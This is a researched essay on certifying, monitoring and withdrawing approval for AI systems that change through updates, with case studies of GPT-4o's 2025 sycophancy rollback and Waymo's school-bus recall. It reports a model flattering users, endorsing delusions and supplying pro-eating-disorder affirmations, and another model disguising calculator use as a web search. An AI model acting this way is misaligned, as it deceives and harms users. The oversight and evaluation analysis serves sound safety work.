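OpenAI weighed the favourable numbers against the testers' doubts and released the update. Users soon found that it praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it supplied them. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against OpenAI's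 own model specification, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

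The user trial was weak evidence because OpenAI had trained the model partly to please users and then tested whether it pleased users, so the trial was likely to repeat the error in the training. GPT-4o's history could not have shown that the new update was safe either. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Five harmless updates in a row would support, with 95% confidence, only the claim that fewer than about 45% of such updates do harm.

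OpenAI then said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and made-up facts as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes and their known limitations. Letting testers' doubts block a release is the most useful of these changes, because a sycophancy test would not catch the next unexpected problem. But it depends on managers being willing to delay a product over an impression that nobody can yet measure.

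### Fixed test suites and side-by-side trials

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact regression suite, a fixed set of tests that covers the system's main tasks and known failures. The maker repeats these tests whenever the model, the prompts or the main documents change, and then accepts the change or restores the earlier version. The new version may use different words, but it must not introduce factual errors, weaken refusals or leak more private data.

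Such a suite takes few resources to run and is good at preventing old faults from returning. It becomes less useful as developers gradually choose versions that do well on its questions, so the final decision, like certification, needs a second set that developers never see. Neither set would have revealed the misbehaviour on fishing trips unless someone had thought to include fishing.

A side-by-side trial gives the old and new versions the same inputs, which makes differences between them much easier to detect. Suppose each version answers about 95% of 10,000 questions correctly. If the assessor gives each version a different random sample, the measured difference between their scores will typically be off by about 31 answers due to chance. If both receive the same questions and only 100 answers change between right and wrong, the typical error is about 10. The assessor should also read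 the answers that became worse, since they may all concern the same group of customers.

OpenAI now does something similar with real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how the company takes recent conversations with the old model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Another advantage of replay is that the conversations do not look like tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all conventional test questions.

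The study also measured how well a predecessor's record predicts its successor's behaviour. The simplest forecast was that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common in GPT-5.4 as in the previous model. Replay was more accurate than this forecast for only 11 of the 20 kinds and had no advantage overall. But it was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The old record is therefore a good guide to most behaviour, but is less reliable for behaviour that an update has changed, which is what the assessor most needs to know about.

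Replay can also be badly wrong. In one deceptive behaviour, the model used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay system and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix. Replay has a more basic limit in measuring rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit would occur almost 5,000 times.

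An outside assessor cannot see the company's conversations but can use public ones. Forecasts based on a public collection from 2023 and 2024 were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The public-data forecasts are still accurate enough to detect a large deterioration in a common behaviour.

### Small changes and gradual releases

Limiting the size of each update would make evidence from the earlier version more relevant, but only if someone can measure size in a way that predicts how much behaviour will change. The number of changed parameters is a poor measure. *Alteron* (2026) tested successive versions of a text classifier on inputs altered in ways that should not have changed its decisions. Storing the parameters less precisely, which changes nearly all of them, led to only one flagged regression. Training a smaller model to imitate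 the larger one led to the most.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests that the kind of change matters more than the amount. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to the model's persona. Suppressing this pattern throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, but applying the equivalent restriction to the parameter updates left it at 26.6%. A certifier who allowed only updates that met the second restriction would therefore have prevented almost none of the misbehaviour.

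Limiting the share of answers that may change is more sensible, but a model can stay within an overall limit and still completely change one narrow behavior. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports how Anthropic's Haiku models handled Python code that contained small built-in tests. Haiku 3 kept all of the tests, Haiku 3.5 deleted all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept all of them. A company that relied on those tests would have lost them in one update, even if most other answers had stayed the same. The limit should therefore apply separately to each task that matters to users. Makers should also test the complete update, since OpenAI's changes caused trouble only in combination. They should put few changes into each release so that they can find the cause if something goes wrong.

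Gradual release limits the number of people an unnoticed regression can harm. If OpenAI had released its update to 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, it would have reached 5 million people instead of up to 500 million. A failure that affects one user in 100,000 each week would still have appeared about 50 times in the first week, often enough to notice if someone was counting it. One that affects one user in 10 million would have appeared about once every two weeks. But OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group, and the trial failed to reveal the problem because it measured whether users liked the answers. A longer trial with the same measure would probably have been just as reassuring.

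Rollback, or restoring the previous version, limits how long a bad update can do harm. It also lets the assessor rely on the old version's test record again, provided the conditions of use have not changed. The maker has to keep the old version ready to run and make sure it still works with data the new one has saved. If the update also closed a security hole, rollback reopens it, so makers should release security fixes separately from retrained models wherever they can.

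## Monitoring the system in service and withdrawing approval

A gradual release or a rollback limits harm only if someone notices that the new version is causing it. Post-market monitoring means collecting evidence on a system's behaviour once people are using it. It requires recording how much people use the system, identifying wrong outputs, detecting a change in the failure rate and acting on it. For the bank's card-fee assistant, that could mean storing every conversation, comparing every stated fee with the price list, counting the errors each day, and switching the assistant off when the count passes a limit that the bank and its assessor agreed beforehand.

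Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require providers to collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use. They must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, so a provider that rarely looks for failures will have little to report.

### Why the correct answer comes late or never

Wrong card fees are easy to count because the bank has a price list, but most AI systems have no such reference. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes two companies that discovered their models' errors too late. Instacart, a grocery delivery service, used a model to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. The model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic suddenly changed what people bought. Zillow, a property company, paid too much for houses because nobody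 had adjusted its pricing model to a changing market. It lost $304 million and closed the programme in November 2021. A company learns what a house it bought is worth only when it sells it, and in the meantime it uses the same model to price many more.

Some of a system's decisions can't be checked because their outcomes are never observed. A bank that refuses a loan does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid it, and an employer never sees the work of people its software rejected. The records include bad loans and bad hires but not wrongly rejected applicants, so monitoring that relies on them catches only one of the two kinds of mistake.

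The X-ray program has a similar problem. A radiologist who looks at a flagged image can spot a false alarm within minutes, but the hospital may learn of a missed case of pneumonia only if the patient gets worse and returns there. The hospital can find missed cases by having doctors reread a random sample of unflagged images. If one patient in ten has pneumonia and the program catches 92% of them, about 1% of the unflagged images are misses, so the doctors would have to reread about 1,000 images to find ten.

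Software can also compare new inputs with those in the certification test, even when the correct answers aren't known. It might show that bedside X-rays have risen from 5% of the images to 40%. That is a good reason to check the program, but it doesn't show that it is making more mistakes. The experts whom Brecker and colleagues interviewed said that such tools detect deviations only after they occur, mostly cover only parts of a system, and can cost so much that the system is no longer worth running.

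### How long an alarm takes

Suppose a certificate allows one incident per million uses, and the monitor counts incidents over 10 million uses. A system exactly at the limit causes 10 incidents on average, but chance typically moves the count by about three in either direction. If incidents are independent, the probability of exactly k of them is

e⁻¹⁰ × 10ᵏ / k!

These probabilities add up to 4.9% for 16 or more incidents, so an alarm set at 16 will go off needlessly about 5% of the time. If the failure rate doubles, the average rises to 20 and the alarm will go off about 84% of the time.

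The same alarm works for any rare event, provided that the monitor waits until it would expect 10. How long that takes depends on the event:

| Event | Accepted rate | Use needed to expect 10 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer from a chatbot | 1 per million answers | 10 million answers | 14 minutes at a billion answers a day |
| Wrong card fee | 1 per 1,000 answers | 10,000 answers | 1 day at 10,000 answers a day |
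| Road injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 13 million miles | 3 weeks at 4 million miles a week |
| Road death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 917 million miles | 4.4 years at 4 million miles a week |

The chatbot's 14 minutes assume that someone recognises every harmful answer, which is the main difficulty. Road deaths are hard to monitor because the test takes so long that a maker updating its cars every month would release more than 50 versions before it ended. At the accepted rate, the expected number of deaths in one month of driving is about 0.19. If one version doubled the danger and the next one repaired it, the expected number would rise to 0.38 for that month, and no monitor could detect the increase.

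Repeating the test also produces more false alarms. Over 12 separate periods, the chance of at least one is 45%. Raising the limit from 16 to 20 incidents cuts that chance to about 4%, but the test then detects a doubling only 53% of the time in the first period and 78% of the time within two.

The count also depends on what share of incidents people report. If users report a third of them and a newspaper story prompts them to report two thirds, the failure rate will seem to have doubled. If the share reported halves while the true rate doubles, the count will stay the same. An assessor should therefore prefer a source that records incidents whether or not anyone complains, as the cameras on Austin's school buses did.

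### Waymo and the school buses

Texas, like other US states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), some of its cars failed to stay stopped because of a software release dated 20 August 2025 that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, so the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Testing each feature by itself is likely to miss this type of regression.

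On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded the first event that the company later traced to this fault. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around the front of a stopped bus and along its side, close to children getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists a single incident but calls earlier ones highly likely, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. This reasoning is sound, since it is very unlikely that the only such event would have been caught on video.

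The news from Atlanta led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its own records. The district had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass them illegally. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, no bus driver had reported a Waymo, but the footage showed Waymos repeatedly passing buses illegally.

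Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October, the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule. It installed the fix in every affected car between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event. On 20 November, the district's lawyers wrote that they had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. In one of these, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

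Those five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than the district believed, because some of the cars may not have received it yet. They show more clearly that the letter was ineffective, since Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and kept operating its cars.

On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo by email whether it had stopped, had a fix and would file a recall. Waymo filed one on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. Every car already had the new software by then, so the recall did not change how the cars drove, but it put the fault and the remedy on the public record. Waymo attributed 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

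In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports two or three more violations after the test, and the total reached 24 by mid-January. The test could not have ruled these out, because even 100 correct stops in those four hours would, by the rule of three, support only the claim that the cars fail less than 3% of the time.

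At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its preliminary findings on 3 March as *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which leaves the probable cause open. Changing how the car weighs blocking a bus against waiting for it would not prevent this error. If a car relies on remote staff, its certificate has to cover them and the questions they are sent.

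NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query on 6 November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine whether Waymo's software fix was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The article also mentions six violations recorded by public schools in Atlanta, in addition to those in Austin. NHTSA has not found that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many "most" represents.

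Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Both statements can be true if later changes worked where the November fix did not. April to early November includes about 19 school weeks, in which Austin alone would have recorded almost 30 violations at the previous autumn's rate. Having no citations would therefore be strong evidence of improvement, if Waymo still drives in the same places at the same times and the police still issue citations as they did before.

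### What the crash record left out

These violations caused no injuries or collisions, so they do not appear in any of the crash rates that Waymo publishes. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that when the company announced its recall, its safety chief said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. That figure could be accurate even though a fault had sent cars past children for weeks.

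Waymo also said the fix had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That is a low standard, since Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and on the morning of 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo would account for about 0.8% of the district's annual total. Whether that is better or worse than human drivers depends on Waymo's share of the traffic around stopped buses.

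Counting violations directly would have been much quicker than waiting for crashes. In January, Waymo said its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, according to Education Week (2026). Suppose the true number is 5,000 a week, and an authority accepts one violation per 5,000 encounters. At that rate, 10 violations would be expected in 10 weeks, compared with 4.4 years for 10 deaths. The authority could detect a higher rate even sooner, since four violations in the first week would be very unlikely at the accepted rate.

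However, an authority can only count violations that someone thought to define. Waymo's monitoring detected the problem, but the public learned its extent from a video in Atlanta and from cameras that Austin had bought to catch human drivers. Most AI systems have no comparable outside source of evidence.

### Certificates that narrow and widen

Under *dynamic certification*, an authority approves a system for particular uses in particular contexts and keeps revising those approvals as evidence comes in. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes this in place of a fixed set of tests that a system passes once. The authority could prohibit use in some situations or allow it only with closer supervision. The paper cites the FDA's procedures as proof that something similar can work, though it acknowledges that they could not be applied directly to autonomous systems. *Navigating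 the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024) adds real-time monitoring and a record of the reasons for each decision.

Waymo has already narrowed its own operations in this way. According to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits in 2026 after finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, and kept them tighter while it worked on a remedy. It also restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways. But Waymo chose those limits itself, and it refused when the Austin district asked for a limit on hours. Under dynamic certification, an authority could have removed school-bus hours from the permitted contexts in November 2025 and restored them once there was enough evidence to do so.

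The authority would then need a way to collect that evidence. By the rule of three, it would take 15,000 school-bus encounters without a violation to support a limit of one violation per 5,000. Cars cannot collect this evidence if they may not drive near school buses. Waymo could put safety drivers in the cars during the hours when school buses run, which would protect the children and still show what the software does. This would be expensive, but less expensive than keeping the cars parked for eight hours of every school day.

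Updates are harder to handle. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) says that after a change, an assessor need only document and test the changed parameters and do a form of regression testing. That is reasonable if a maker replaces a camera, but the experts in Brecker and colleagues' study said that after retraining, assessors very often have to examine the whole system again.

In the 2010s, certifiers faced an easier form of this problem with online services assembled from different components each time they ran. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Certification of Machine Learning-Based Distributed Systems Behavior*, recall that certifiers inferred the properties of the whole service from its certified components and rechecked those properties whenever a component changed. This worked because each component behaved predictably. For machine learning, they propose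 separate certificates for the training data, the training process and the finished model. In their example, a malware detector passes on its data but fails on its process because its developers left out the step that trains it against attacks. After an update with new data, an assessor could at least keep the process certificate if the training process had not changed.

Brecker and colleagues also oppose fixed periods of validity, such as three years, because the world can change abruptly while the system stays the same. They want assessors to set the period for each system based on continued observation of its inputs and surroundings. Their evidence is 25 interviews from 2022, in which one consultant answered a question about future performance with "we hope and pray". Abolishing fixed dates would go too far, since monitoring can miss a problem and someone has to reassess the system when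 a certificate expires. A certificate can have a final date and a list of events that end it sooner.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) suggests a signed, machine-readable file that states the permitted use, the conditions, the expiry date and whether the authority has suspended or revoked approval. A hospital's software could check the file before starting the system, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. The format is useful, but the proposed rule for granting approval is not ready to use. It requires high scores on five measures but defines two of them, risk and effects on third parties, as amounts of harm, so as written it would reject systems whose expected harm is low.

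### Who pays, and who holds the data

Continuous assessment is expensive when people have to judge the outputs. If the bank had no price list, a reviewer who needed two minutes per answer would take 333 hours to check 10,000 of them. Because the bank repeats the test every month, this would be work for about two full-time employees. Brecker and colleagues report that such costs are among the main reasons companies avoid systems that keep learning in use. Those companies may be left with a static system that slowly becomes outdated, which is not obviously safer.

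The maker usually holds the data too. To learn how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses, NHTSA had to send the company a formal request for information in December 2025. Waymo also decided which citations to attribute to the fault. An authority can make reporting a condition of approval, as the Dutch authority did with Tesla, but it still depends on the maker to recognise and report incidents. Random checks of the maker's reports against an independent source, such as bus cameras or insurance claims, would show how many incidents are missing.

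Developers of general-purpose models have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

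This is a large improvement on testing a model from outside, because a resident assessor can see incidents that the company never announces and can ask how the company trained a model. But the comparison with banks is too generous, because a bank examiner works for an authority with legal powers and the bank cannot end the arrangement. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and an assessor who hopes to stay has a reason to soften criticism. A certifier could reduce this pressure with a fixed-term contract that the company cannot cancel after a critical report. Reports also need to be prompt, because a company may replace a model within months, and a late report would then describe one that few people still use.

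Resident assessors also have no power to take a model off the market. They can publish their findings, but someone else has to act on them.

### Withdrawing approval

Under Article 44 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. The body must give reasons, and the provider can appeal.

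The most prominent withdrawal so far followed no such procedure. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order issued that June had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) discusses how this became a licensing system in practice. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

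A government may have good reasons to act quickly and to keep some of those reasons secret, especially if a model can attack computer networks. But without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell which requirement the models had failed or whether they met it on 1 July. The case also doesn't show other developers what to test. Customers gain little assurance from the models' return, because the models may have been fixed, or the government may have negotiated or changed its mind.

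The case shows that a model on its developer's own servers can become unavailable within days, so its customers need a plan for losing it. If the bank's assistant ran on a withdrawn model, the bank would need either a second model that its assessor had already tested or enough telephone staff to answer the questions. Without such plans, the authority would be reluctant to withdraw a faulty model that many hospitals or banks relied on.

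Waymo could repair 3,067 cars in 12 days because it owned all of them and knew which software each one ran. A developer that publishes its model's parameters has neither advantage. Anyone can copy the files, and the copies remain even if the developer deletes the original. A copy can run on a computer with no internet connection, so the developer cannot switch it off, install a fix or count how often it fails. People also retrain these models and share the results, which have different hashes and often different names. Even a complete list of the original's downloads would therefore not let an authority find every model derived from it.

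After a model's parameters have been published, an authority can still order hosting companies to stop offering it and forbid banks and hospitals to use it. Most regulated businesses would obey, but someone who wants the model for an attack would not. Tests before release have to cover misuse and later retraining as well as ordinary use, because the developer cannot take the model back if the tests miss something.
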